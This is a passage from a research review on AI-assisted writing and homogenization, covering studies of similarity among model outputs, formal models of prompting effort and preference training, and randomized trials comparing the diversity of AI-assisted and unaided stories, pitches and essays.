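Translation research also shows that judging edits only as corrections can miss how they vary the text. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) describes a scheme that sorts edits by their effect on quality, with labels such as "good correction," "superfluous modification" and "incorrect modification." Replacing an acceptable common word with an equally acceptable rare one would probably be labelled "superfluous," although this kind of edit would restore variety.

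Lower variety within a text doesn't prove that different translators' texts are alike, because two translators could each use a small vocabulary and still choose different words. Toral suggests that future work test this directly by collecting several translations of the same source and checking whether the post-edited ones overlap more than those made from scratch. The closest result in Toral's review comes from Michael Carl and Moritz Schaeffer, who studied several professionals' versions of the same texts in 2017 and found less variation in word choice after post-editing. For stories, Li and colleagues compared human and AI revision in an experiment that assigned each stage of the writing separately.

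## Formal models and tests of AI alone: why first drafts are alike and what more prompting can change

An editor has less to change when an AI draft is unusual than when it is much the same as everybody else's. To find out how alike these drafts are, several research teams have compared unedited drafts from many models given the same prompt, or from one model given the same prompt many times.

### How alike the answers are

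Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, asked whether texts become similar only because many people use the same chatbot. The details here come from their 2025 preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same*. They gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. For the main comparison they kept seven models, each from a different developer, so that closely related models wouldn't inflate the similarity. They measured distance as one minus the cosine between two sets of answers, so higher numbers mean more variety.

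| Test | Average distance between people | Average distance between models |
|---|---|---|
| List creative uses for an object, such as a fork | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Write a chain of words, each suggested by the last | 0.835 | 0.534 |
| List ten words as unrelated as possible | 0.819 | 0.665 |

Judged one at a time, the models' answers were about as original as the people's, slightly better on the first and third tests and slightly worse on the second. But the models' answers were more like each other than the people's were. Part of that gap came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses for an object, the distances between answers were 0.850 for people and 0.708 for models. In a separate test, answers from five models in Meta's Llama family differed from each other about as much on average (0.441) as answers from unrelated models (0.445).

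Wenger and Kenett chose lists of words rather than drafts because a shared style could make two stories look alike even when their content differs.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used requests closer to what people type into a chatbot. They took 100 open-ended requests from WildChat and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which the main paper covers. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

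Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, agree that the answers are concentrated but object to the baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* compared them only with answers to unrelated prompts, which have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.11. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a length and a tone whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore took answers from the original study and paired those that responded to the same prompt with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, so a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief can count as "convergence". Some excess similarity remains, since ordinary same-prompt pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated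 pairs as a reference for the scale only.

Similarity can also be measured without the cosine, by counting the answers that share an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, though some of these also offered other metaphors. The share was 90.2% for the older models. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it makes the hivemind claim look stronger than most of the other topics would.

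People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study shows how often they would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but didn't use it because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. Wenger and Kenett did have a human group, whose answers were about as varied as those earlier researchers had collected in person before chatbots were common. The best-controlled evidence that models vary less than people therefore comes from short word tests. Li and colleagues also found that all-AI stories resembled one another more than all-human stories did, but the size of the gap for letters, reports or essays is less certain.

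### Why the typical answer wins

A single model repeats itself because it fills the gaps in a short prompt with choices its training has made likely. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes similarities between different models to overlapping web text, the shared training task of predicting the next word, and similar fine-tuning. Wenger gives much the same explanation in a Duke University article. Jiang and colleagues add that some models may have learned from other models' output, but companies keep their training details private, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributes.

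Fine-tuning usually includes training on human preferences. Raters score or compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that this step narrows the output because raters favor familiar text. They tested for this preference in 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score, but raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful, meaning the one that was more probable under a model without preference training.

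Zhang and colleagues then worked out what a model would learn from such ratings if the training worked perfectly:

$$P_{\text{after}}(y)\;\propto\;P_{\text{before}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\times e^{\,q(y)/\beta}$$

Here *P*<sub>before</sub> and *P*<sub>after</sub> are the probabilities of answer *y* to a given prompt before and after preference training. The true quality of the answer is *q*(*y*), α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text, and β is how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behavior. If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power 1 + α/β changes their relative probabilities. Suppose three equally good names for a character start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a power of 2, they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Creative tasks often have many equally good answers, so the raters' slight preference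 for typical text can strongly affect which one the model gives.

The 6,874 pairs don't fully separate a taste for the familiar from other preferences, because typical text may also be clearer or better organized, which a score for correctness wouldn't capture. The narrowing isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, give more varied answers than the target. But it notes that collecting more ratings doesn't remove the raters' bias.

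### When telling the AI what you want takes effort

Even an AI without any such bias would return similar drafts if its users told it little. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) shows this with a mathematical model of rational users and a perfect AI.

In their model, a single number represents each user's preference for the text, such as how long an abstract should be or how far an article should lean to the right. Preferences follow a normal distribution, which the AI has learned correctly from its training. A user sends a noisy signal of their preference through prompts, further conversation or edits. The AI returns the answer with the smallest expected squared error, which is a weighted average of the signal and the population's mean preference. The noisier the signal, the more weight the mean gets. With no signal, the AI returns the mean, which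 is the default draft.

A more precise signal costs more effort. Users therefore minimize the sum of two losses, the mismatch between wish and text and the cost of communicating, or they do the work alone at a fixed cost. Castro and colleagues prove that this sorts people by how unusual their wishes are:

- People with common wishes accept the default and send no information.
- People with less common wishes explain what they want, and explain more the more unusual it is.
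- People with the most unusual wishes write without AI, because explaining would cost more than writing.

People at the outer edge of the first group, for whom the default is just good enough to keep, end up with text furthest from what they wanted. If everyone uses the AI, the finished texts vary less than what people wanted, and they vary even less as it takes more effort to tell the AI what to write. If people can also work alone, some variety returns when that effort is very high, because the users with the most unusual wishes stop using the AI.

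Castro and colleagues also consider what happens when each generation of AI learns from texts the previous one helped produce. The distribution narrows, unusual wishes become harder to convey, and variety can shrink further with each generation. In simulations where everyone used the AI, adding a little human writing to the training data helped, but how much depended on who wrote it. Texts from the most unusual 1% of people kept the variance at 0.57, while texts from the most typical 50% kept it at only 0.05.

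### A worked illustration

The effect of repeated prompting is easier to see in a simplified version of the model by Castro and colleagues. They treat a whole conversation as one signal, and this report adds a separate count of prompts.

Suppose wishes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each prompt reveals the writer's wish with an independent error, also of variance 1. After *n* prompts the average of the signals has an error variance of 1/*n*, and the AI's best guess is that average multiplied by *n*/(*n*+1). The variance of the outputs across all writers is then

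$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^2\left(1+\frac1n\right)=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

and the average squared mismatch between output and wish is 1/(*n*+1).

| Prompts that reveal the wish | Variance of outputs | Average mismatch | Reduction from the latest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The first prompt reduces the mismatch as much as all later prompts combined could. If the effort of writing a prompt counts as 0.1 in the same units as the mismatch, the second prompt is worth writing and the third is not. If all writers follow that rule, they stop after two prompts without making a mistake, yet their texts still lack a third of the original variance.

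Writers who know how unusual their wishes are will stop prompting at different points. For a writer with wish θ, the expected mismatch after *n* prompts is (θ² + *n*)/(*n*+1)². Someone with a wish of 2, far from the average, starts with a mismatch of 4 and does best to stop after four prompts, when the mismatch has fallen to 0.32. Someone with a wish of 0.2 starts at 0.04 and is better off accepting the draft, because the error in one vague prompt is larger than the wish's distance from the default and would raise the mismatch to 0.26.

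Real prompts aren't equally informative. One sentence with the plot of a story may convey more than ten requests for a livelier tone. In the formal model, writers' wishes are also fixed before they see a draft. If anchoring pulls those wishes toward the draft, variety falls further, and writers would not restore it however easy it was to tell the AI what they wanted.

### Different, or closer to what the writer wants

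The illustration also shows that a more distinctive draft can fit what the writer wanted less well. Suppose that after one prompt the AI, instead of returning its best guess, picks at random from all the wishes that fit the prompt, in proportion to how likely each is. The variance of outputs rises from 0.50 to 1.00, so the texts are as varied as the wishes, but the average mismatch between text and wish also doubles, from 0.50 to 1.00.

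When writers tell the AI more about what they want, the texts become more varied and match each writer's intention more closely. Random sampling only adds variety. A similarity score across the finished texts can't distinguish these two sources of variety, because it doesn't compare each text with what its writer intended. Castro and colleagues expect random sampling to reduce homogenization but not eliminate it in their fuller model, where users choose how much to explain.

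### Why rivals gain by differing

Some writers benefit from a text that differs from everyone else's, whether or not it matches what they wanted beforehand. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, studies people who compete for the same readers or customers and lose out when their output resembles a rival's.

In the simplest example, two producers choose between two types of content, worth 3 and 2, and split the value if they choose the same type. In terms of writing, these could be a popular plot and a less popular one. If both always choose the popular plot, each gets 1.5. A writer who switches gets 2. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, each writer chooses the popular plot with a probability *p* at which both plots pay equally well:

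$$3\left(1-\frac p2\right)=2\left(1-\frac{1-p}{2}\right)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac45$$

Each then expects 1.8. Each would expect 1.9 if both chose the popular plot only three times in five, but then either could gain by choosing it more often. Raghavan proves that, beyond this example, more competitors lead to more variety, but still less than would be best for everyone together.

The proof assumes that rewording a prompt can't change which answers a model ranks above others, only how strongly it concentrates on the top ones. To test the theory without that assumption, Raghavan had six small open models play Scattergories, a word game in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. The best settings became more random as the number of players grew. Llama 3.1 was the best model for a single player, giving valid answers 92% of the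 time, compared with 68% for Phi-3.5. With more players, Phi-3.5 overtook Llama because it had a wider range of valid answers. Raghavan tentatively suggests that Llama's more extensive preference training is the reason.

The incentive to write something different depends on the setting. A novelist loses readers to a similar novel, but a teacher's problem set is no worse if another teacher has assigned the same one, and a letter to a landlord gains nothing from being unlike other letters.

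### Ways to prompt for variety

The most direct method is to give the model more context. A writer who supplies a plot, a reader or a personal memory adds information in Castro and colleagues' sense, so the draft should become both more distinctive and closer to the intent. Small changes in wording do much less. Raghavan tried 11 prompts at three levels of randomness on each of the six models, including prompts that asked for answers nobody else would think of. A clustering program that used only the rankings of the answers still grouped all the results correctly by model, so changing the model mattered more than changing the prompt. *IDEAFix* (2026) finds that detailed briefs and prompting strategies make single ideas more novel, but that ideas from different models stay within a shared range, mostly digital and technological products.

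Other methods ask for variety without saying what the writer wants.

| Method | Measured gain | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding bold answers and promising the model $200 (Wenger and Kenett) | Average distance between models rose from 0.459 to 0.576 | People's answers were still further apart, at 0.738 |
| Adding a persona, a poet known for startling imagery (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Embeddings spread over about three times as many directions | No significant rise in the number of distinct ideas; quality not measured |
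| Raising the temperature (Raghavan) | Fewer identical answers | More invalid answers |
| Asking for several candidates with probabilities (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.6–2.1 times the diversity of a direct request in creative writing | Quality falls if one request asks for too many |

Wenger and Kenett also told the models to be bland and unoriginal, and this increased the distance too, to 0.492. Any change from the standard instruction may therefore add a little variety, which makes the first result look less impressive.

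The persona changed the ideas as well as the wording. Among answers that Schaeffer and colleagues could assign to one idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of all answers that they couldn't assign to any idea roughly doubled, which makes the result hard to interpret. If thousands of writers used the same poet persona, the images it produces most often might become a new default.

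Temperature is a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. If ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the model's score for a word or word fragment *t*, the program picks *t* with probability proportional to exp(ℓ<sub>t</sub>/τ), where τ is the temperature. At 0 the program always picks the top candidate, and at higher values the probabilities become more equal. When Llama 3.1 played Scattergories at higher temperatures, much of the added variety consisted of wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2.0 with min-p, a method that drops very unlikely words to keep the text coherent, but 61.2% of the similarities stayed above 0.8.

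Jiang and colleagues argue from results like these that developers need to change how they train models, because sampling settings leave the work to users. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys ways to do that, such as keeping rare but good answers in the training data. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of min-p is weak evidence about other methods, since a reanalysis of its inventors' data found no gain in diversity. Providers could also reword prompts automatically, so that users don't have to do anything.

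Asking for several candidates works differently, because a model asked for one joke typically gives the most familiar one, while a model asked for a range of jokes typically gives a varied list. In the version Zhang and colleagues call verbalized sampling, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee, each with its probability. The method also raised human ratings of the creative writing by 25.7%, and more capable models gained more. The probabilities may not be essential. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on simple questions with many possible answers and compared it with a plain request for a list of all the answers. GPT-4o covered 94.1% of the answers with the plain request and 92.2% with probabilities. In creative writing, however, Zhang and colleagues report that their method beat plain lists.

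A varied list makes finished texts more varied only if writers choose different items from it. If everyone picks the safest of the five, little changes. But choosing takes less effort than explaining, since a writer who can't describe the ending they want may recognize it among five. Random variation between drafts could therefore help writers get closer to the text they want. Some participants in the randomized trials did ask for several drafts. Raghavan leaves open how much a small number of choices would reduce homogenization.

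## Randomized trials with free use of a chatbot: drafts, rewriting and diversity

Tests of models alone don't show what people do with the drafts. In a few experiments, researchers have randomly given some people a chatbot and others none, let the first group use it more or less freely, and compared the finished texts. The most detailed evidence on diversity comes from two trials by Jo and Raghavan, who also varied whether participants had a reason to be different.

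### Two tasks and two rewards

In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories. In the other, 400 people wrote a brief pitch for a digital camera, working from a list of facts such as its 5× zoom and two-hour battery. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini beside the text editor, and the other half wrote without it. All came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The software kept the browser in full screen and blocked pasting from other windows, so the unaided writers couldn't easily use a chatbot.

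Jo and Raghavan also randomized the reward. Half the story writers read that they were entering a competition with thousands of submissions, where only the most original entries, at most the top quarter, would earn a bonus. The other half imagined an introductory writing class, where any story that scored well enough for organization and technique would earn one. The pitch writers were randomly assigned similar rewards, but their rubric scored clear and complete product information. Everyone eventually received the same small bonus, but nobody knew that while writing.

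The story writers had up to five minutes to outline a character, setting, conflict and ending without AI before they saw the editor. This may have anchored them less to the chatbot's ideas, so the story trial could understate how alike AI-assisted stories are in ordinary use. The pitch writers had no outlining stage.

### Nearly everyone asked for a full draft

Participants with the chatbot sent it three or four prompts on average. Jo and Raghavan sorted these by what they asked for.

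| | Stories | Pitches |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for a full draft | 30% | 60% |
| Requests for an edit | 38% | 7% |
| Requests for ideas or opinions | 14% | 28% |
| Spelling and grammar checks, and other requests | 18% | 5% |
| People who asked for at least one full draft | 91% | 83% |

Jo and Raghavan think pitch writers seldom asked the chatbot for edits because such a short text leaves little room for rephrasing. Fixing a sentence in a 110-word pitch by hand may also be quicker than explaining to the chatbot what is wrong with it.

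Story writers who had the chatbot took 18.6 minutes on average, only two minutes less than those without it (20.6). Reading and judging the chatbot's drafts took time, and both groups believed that a bonus depended on the result.

### How much of the similarity survived

The first full drafts were much more alike than the texts people submitted: 43% more similar on average across the seven embedding measures, and 36% more across the measures based on words. Those percentages are hard to interpret, because a cosine has no fixed scale. Jo and Raghavan therefore also calculate how much of the drafts' extra similarity was left at the end:

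$$R=\frac{\text{similarity of finished AI-assisted texts}-\text{similarity of unaided texts}}{\text{similarity of first AI drafts}-\text{similarity of unaided texts}}$$

*R* is 0 if the finished texts are as varied as those by people who wrote alone, and 1 if participants recovered none of the lost variety. The next table gives the result for one widely used encoder, MiniLM, with 95% margins of error. The last column shows for how many of the seven encoders the finished AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than the unaided ones.

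| Task and reward | Extra similarity, first drafts | Extra similarity, finished texts | *R* | Encoders with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, originality | 0.221 | 0.043 | 20% ± 18 | 3 of 7 |
| Stories, quality | 0.196 | 0.062 | 32% ± 19 | 6 of 7 |
| Pitches, originality | 0.157 | 0.030 | 19% ± 23 | 4 of 7 |
| Pitches, quality | 0.173 | 0.117 | 68% ± 21 | 6 of 7 |

The last column adds up to 19 of 28 tests. The tests aren't independent, because each set of seven compares the same texts with different encoders, but the pattern is fairly consistent. In three of the four groups, participants removed most of the similarity, and the finished texts usually remained somewhat more alike than unaided writing. In the fourth group, people writing pitches for quality kept about two-thirds of the similarity.

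*R* combines the effects of revising the model's draft and replacing it, because the finished texts include those of people who dropped the draft and wrote their own. The figures don't show how much of the recovery comes from each.

### Wording and structure

The story writers recovered more variety in wording than in whatever the encoders detect. Their first drafts shared more word sequences than unaided stories did, but by submission none of the word-based measures showed a significant difference. Some averages even pointed the other way, with AI-assisted stories slightly less repetitive than unaided ones. (Jo and Raghavan tested only for greater similarity, so they can't say whether that reversal is real.)

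They conclude that participants varied the phrasing but kept more of the shared narrative structure and style. Many of the AI drafts shared a structure. Some opened with "I woke up in", and others with the narrator's name and character. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they suggested a first-person story set within a day, and waking up is an obvious place to start one.

"Structure" only loosely describes what the encoders measure, though, because they mix topic, plot and style. No measure in the trials isolates plot. Even the two encoders meant to capture style gave different results for the stories written for originality. These stories were clearly more alike than unaided ones according to STAR, but the other encoder showed no extra similarity.

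The wording of the finished AI-assisted pitches also remained more alike than that of the unaided ones, with significantly more overlap on two of the word-based measures, BLEU and Rouge-L. Participants had less room to rephrase because they could write at most 125 words and all worked from the same list of camera features.

### When the two rewards began to matter

The software's snapshots also show that AI-assisted stories became steadily more varied over the session. Stories written for originality began to grow more varied than those written for quality after about 12 minutes, around the time many participants had moved from requesting drafts to editing. Jo and Raghavan compared only texts of at least 200 words, so the early averages leave out slower writers. By ten minutes, 71 of the 100 AI users had reached that length, so the later trend is more reliable.

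The first drafts were about equally alike under both rewards. For stories, the difference wasn't significant with any encoder, and for pitches it was significant with only one. The prospect of a prize for originality changed what people did after the first draft, but apparently didn't lead them to write opening prompts that produced more varied drafts.

### Heavy and light adopters

Most participants kept either a large part of the model's text or very little of it. Jo and Raghavan split the AI users at the median adoption score and compared each half with the unaided writers. The table shows with how many encoders the AI users' texts were significantly more alike than the unaided writers' texts.

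| Task and reward | Light adopters | Heavy adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, originality | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Stories, quality | 1 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Pitches, originality | 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Pitches, quality | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

By this count, light adopters in the story trial were hardly distinguishable from people who had no chatbot. They had still used the chatbot, sending just under three prompts on average and spending roughly three minutes composing them. They were more likely than heavy adopters to ask for a full draft, but made far fewer requests after that. Heavy adopters more often went back for partial edits. Asking for a draft is therefore a weak predictor of whether a finished story will resemble other people's, because most light adopters, who kept little of the model's text, had asked for one too.

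The groups were small (around 25 light adopters for each reward in the story trial), so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that they were the same. Under the quality reward, the extra similarity was 0.059 for light adopters and 0.065 for heavy ones when measured with the MiniLM encoder, but 0.017 and 0.112 when measured with STAR.

"Light" adoption also means something different for the pitches. The median adoption score was 0.67 under the originality reward and 0.87 under the quality reward, so a person writing for quality could take three-quarters of the words from the model and still count as a light adopter. That probably explains why light adopters in that group still produced similar pitches.

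### Asking for another draft

In the story trial, 23 people asked for three or more full drafts. From one draft to the next, their texts moved closer to the region of finished human stories on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings. Jo and Raghavan attribute this movement to a mixture of prompting and the participants' own editing, which they could only partly separate. A later draft may contain sentences the participant had written and put back into the chat. The movement also doesn't show that the texts became more different from other participants' stories.

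Story writers rewarded for originality spent up to 50% more time composing prompts than those rewarded for quality, with no matching gain in diversity. Pitch writers rewarded for originality spent hardly any extra effort on prompts, but their texts were markedly more varied. Jo and Raghavan infer that most of the recovered variety came from people's own writing and editing.

The extra prompting may have helped, because the reward's effect on the stories was too uncertain to rule out a real gain. Measured with the MiniLM encoder, the reward offset 30% of the similarity that AI added, with a margin of error of 85 percentage points either way. Also, the theory of costly prompting depends on how much information a prompt gives the model about the story someone wants, and time is a poor measure of that.

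### Experience, and what participants said they did

Practice with AI didn't help people write more distinctive texts. Asked how experienced they were at writing with AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, heavy adopters in the story trial averaged 1.84 and light adopters 1.26. For pitches, the averages were 2.14 and 1.68. Experienced users prompted more and asked for more partial edits, but Jo and Raghavan read the prompts and found no great difference in sophistication.

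They suggest that familiarity leads to trust, and trust to reliance. Another possible explanation is that people who like AI text use it more and keep more of it. Participants rated their own experience after the writing task, so those who had just relied on the chatbot may have rated it slightly higher. Experienced users may also have wanted something the trials didn't measure, such as an easier session.

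When asked about their strategy, most participants said they used the model for a first version and then fixed it themselves. One aimed to "get a very strong baseline and then edit that manually." Even heavy adopters said they adapted the text to their taste or made it sound like them, although many had made only small changes. Like the writers in the reactive writing study, they could feel in charge of a text whose main ideas came from the model.

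Light adopters more often gave up on the drafts, usually because they found them poor. A few objected on principle. A novelist wrote "I severely object to using AI in creative writing," and another participant ignored the chatbot because it made the task too easy. People who wrote for originality talked more about creativity and translating the draft into their own voice, which suggests they expected the model's text to be generic, though they may just have been repeating the instructions.

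### The cost in quality

To check whether greater originality meant lower technical quality, Jo and Raghavan had GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, score every text on the rubric the quality group had seen. Scores ran from 2 to 8. A person also scored 40 of the stories. The person's total matched the model's exactly for 62.5% of them and was within one point for 97.5%.

Texts written with AI scored higher than unaided ones. Texts written for originality scored modestly lower than those written for quality, with or without AI. Jo and Raghavan compared AI-assisted texts with the same score and found that those written for originality were still more varied, so weaker writing doesn't seem to explain the added variety. The difference held for pitches at every score from 5 to 8, and for stories at 5 and 7, the two most common scores.

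The rubric excludes creativity by design, and nobody rated how original the texts were. The trials therefore provide evidence about collective diversity, but they don't show whether readers would have found the more varied stories more original or better.

### What the randomization supports

Participants were randomly assigned to get the chatbot or not, so access to it caused the extra similarity, at least for people like these in one short session. Those given the chatbot also had to prompt it at least once, which some might not have done otherwise. The outlines that story writers made before they saw the chatbot were about equally varied in all groups, so chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the extra similarity.

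The reward was also assigned at random. AI-assisted pitches were significantly more varied under the originality reward on six of the seven encoders. For stories, most of the differences were in the same direction, but none was significant at the 5% level. The story trial had half as many participants, so it may have missed a real effect. Or an open-ended task may already leave people enough room to differ.

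The originality bonus was also a contest for scarce prizes, whereas the quality bonus went to anyone who passed a threshold. The story writers were given different scenes to imagine, a competition for one bonus and a class for the other. People may work harder on a text when they have rivals, whether it is judged on originality or quality. Jo and Raghavan therefore describe the result as a comparison of two incentive regimes. Finding out which difference matters would require adding a contest for quality and a threshold for originality.

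The quality rubric alone can't explain all of the similarity among the pitches. It gave points for including the important facts about the camera, which pushes everyone toward the same content, but the unaided writers had the same rubric, and by the MiniLM encoder their pitches were no more alike under it. The rubric may have had more influence on people who were working from an AI draft, since the effect of the reward was larger with AI than without it on six encoders, and significantly larger on three.

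The study didn't randomize how much of the model's text participants kept. They chose this themselves after seeing the reward and the draft. A participant with an unusual outline might reject the draft because it doesn't fit, and would have written an unusual story anyway. The outline would then explain both why they kept little AI text and why their story was distinctive, so telling someone else to keep less wouldn't necessarily make their story more distinctive. Jo and Raghavan call this part of their analysis purely descriptive.

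The pitches also give reason to doubt that adoption fully explains the reward's effect. The gap between the two reward conditions was about as large among light adopters (0.079 by the MiniLM encoder) as among heavy ones (0.080). Smaller differences in adoption within each half could still matter, but so could things the adoption score doesn't measure, such as which ideas people asked the model to develop.

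### Changing the help instead of the reward

Two other experiments varied the assistant instead of the reward. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), people wrote essays on opinion and creative topics from a New York Times series for students. Some wrote alone, some used one general assistant, and some used two assistants with different roles. Both kinds of help improved the essays, and the pair preserved more diversity of ideas between writers than the single assistant.

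The pair also used two different models, so the benefit could have come from the division of roles, the mix of models, or both. If it came from the mix, using two models would be an easy remedy for an individual writer. It might help less across a whole population of writers, because different companies' models also give similar answers.

*Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 24 students had to write at least 300 words on whether students should choose courses by interest or by job prospects. Eight had no chatbot, eight could use one freely, and eight were limited to three prompts. For the last group, the chatbot gave short, general guidance and encouraged students to develop their own ideas.

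Six of the eight students with free access began writing before they prompted the chatbot, whereas most people in Jo and Raghavan's trials requested a full draft at some point. Students with free access took the longest, averaging 30.4 minutes, compared with 27.8 for the limited group and 22.5 for those who wrote alone. The free-access group used 36% of their prompts for minor revisions. The limited group used 20% for minor revisions and 35% for major ones, perhaps because they saved their few prompts for bigger problems.

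Students with free access wrote essays that were closer to the chatbot's text from their session than students with limited access did. The study's design partly explains this, because a chatbot that gives only brief general advice produces little text for an essay to resemble. Five of the eight students with limited access would have submitted the essay as independent work, compared with two of the eight with free access. With so few students, chance could easily produce this difference (exact test, p ≈ 0.31).

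### Heavy users and the question of money

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied what essays say and whether they sound like their authors. They asked 100 people on Prolific to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote without AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini, now an old model, as they normally would.

Abdulhai and colleagues say on their project page that they sorted the 55 participants who had access to the model into heavy and light users before running the analysis, based on the chat transcripts, the essays and the participants' own estimates. The 28 light users either ignored the model or used it mainly for information or advice. The main comparison is between the heavy users and the people without AI.

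- **Neutrality:** The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users, according to GPT-4o, which classified the essays.
- **Voice:** Heavy users agreed much less that the essay was in their own voice.
- **Creativity:** They also gave lower ratings for creativity, a smaller difference that was just significant (p = 0.04).
- **Satisfaction:** They were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group, and found the writing about as much of a struggle.

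Heavy users' essays also contained half as many pronouns, a sign that fewer of them argued from personal experience. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster apart from the unaided essays, while light users' essays were scattered among the unaided ones. The map is only suggestive, because such maps distort distances and Abdulhai and colleagues don't support it with a diversity score for each group.

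The comparison has the same weakness as the one between heavy and light adopters. The trial assigned access to the model at random, but people chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no firm view on money and happiness has more reason to let the model write the essay, and would be more likely to stay neutral even without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. If light users were neutral as often as the control group, the increase for everyone with access would be about a third instead of 69%.

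The creativity result reflects how participants saw their own part in the work more than how original the text was. Participants answered the question "How creative do you feel you were in writing the essay?" A person who let the model write most of the essay could truthfully give a low answer even if it was full of original ideas.

The sample essays show that the line between light and heavy use can be blurred. One light user asked the model how money leads to happiness, then built an essay around points from its answer, such as basic needs, experiences and freedom. Another pasted in a draft and asked how to make it clearer. The model suggested a new opening, which the finished essay uses word for word. An adoption score would have counted those sentences as the model's. Light users' essays were found to resemble unaided ones, but they can still contain the model's words and ideas.

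### Minimal edits that were not minimal

People might rely heavily on a chatbot out of laziness, so Abdulhai and colleagues also tested a seemingly more careful use, in which a model revises a text that a person has already written. They needed essays that were certain to contain no AI text, along with a record of how their writers revised them.

*ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022) describes such a collection. Eighty-six people, mostly university students, read the same article about self-driving cars and wrote an opinion piece for or against them. A few days later they received comments from an expert and revised the piece. Abdulhai and colleagues date the essays to 2021. *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing* (Afrin, Kashefi and colleagues, 2021) had already reported on all 86 writers by May 2021, about 18 months before ChatGPT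 appeared.

Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku with five instructions, and compared the results with the writers' own second drafts. The models changed the essays far more than the writers had, and mostly in the same direction, while the writers' small changes went in varied directions. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and used 57–90% more adjectives, whereas the writers changed their use of hardly any part of speech by more than 5%. Some of the models' edits removed doubts that the writers had expressed about self-driving cars.

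The finding that attracts most attention is that this happened even when the models were asked for minimal edits, but the instruction labeled "minimal" in the appendix doesn't ask for minimal edits. The table shows how far the essays moved, as measured with the MiniLM encoder. Ranges cover versions with and without the expert's comments.

| Label | Instruction to the model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
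|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar length | 0.31–0.35 | 0.24–0.29 |
| Expansion | Expand on the ideas with more detail and depth | 0.35 | 0.36–0.38 |

The models were told to rewrite the essays, so the large changes don't show that models ignore requests for restraint. The grammar instruction comes closest to such a request, and it produced shifts several times smaller. The rewriting result is still useful because people do type "rewrite this" when they want a light polish, and they may not expect so much of the essay to change.

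Abdulhai and colleagues argue that even grammar edits altered the meaning, and they give examples in which a claim changed. The examples show that this can happen, but not how often. In some of the grammar tests, the model also received the expert's comments on the first draft. According to Kashefi and colleagues, those comments covered problems such as an inconsistent sequence of ideas, so the model was told to correct grammar but also advised to fix much more. With another encoder, from Google, adding the comments roughly tripled the shift, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini.

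There is also a gap between moving in one direction and becoming alike. Suppose the embeddings of two essays are *x* and *y*, and a model's edit moves both by the same amount *v*. The difference between them is then

$$(x+v)-(y+v)=x-y,$$

which is what it was before. The essays have all become more like the model's prose, but they are as far from one another as ever. Homogenization requires them to converge, so that essays which start far apart move more toward a common region than those already near it. The maps in the paper look consistent with some convergence, but arrows that point the same way don't prove it. A comparison of average similarity before and after editing, as in Jo and Raghavan's trials, would have settled the question.

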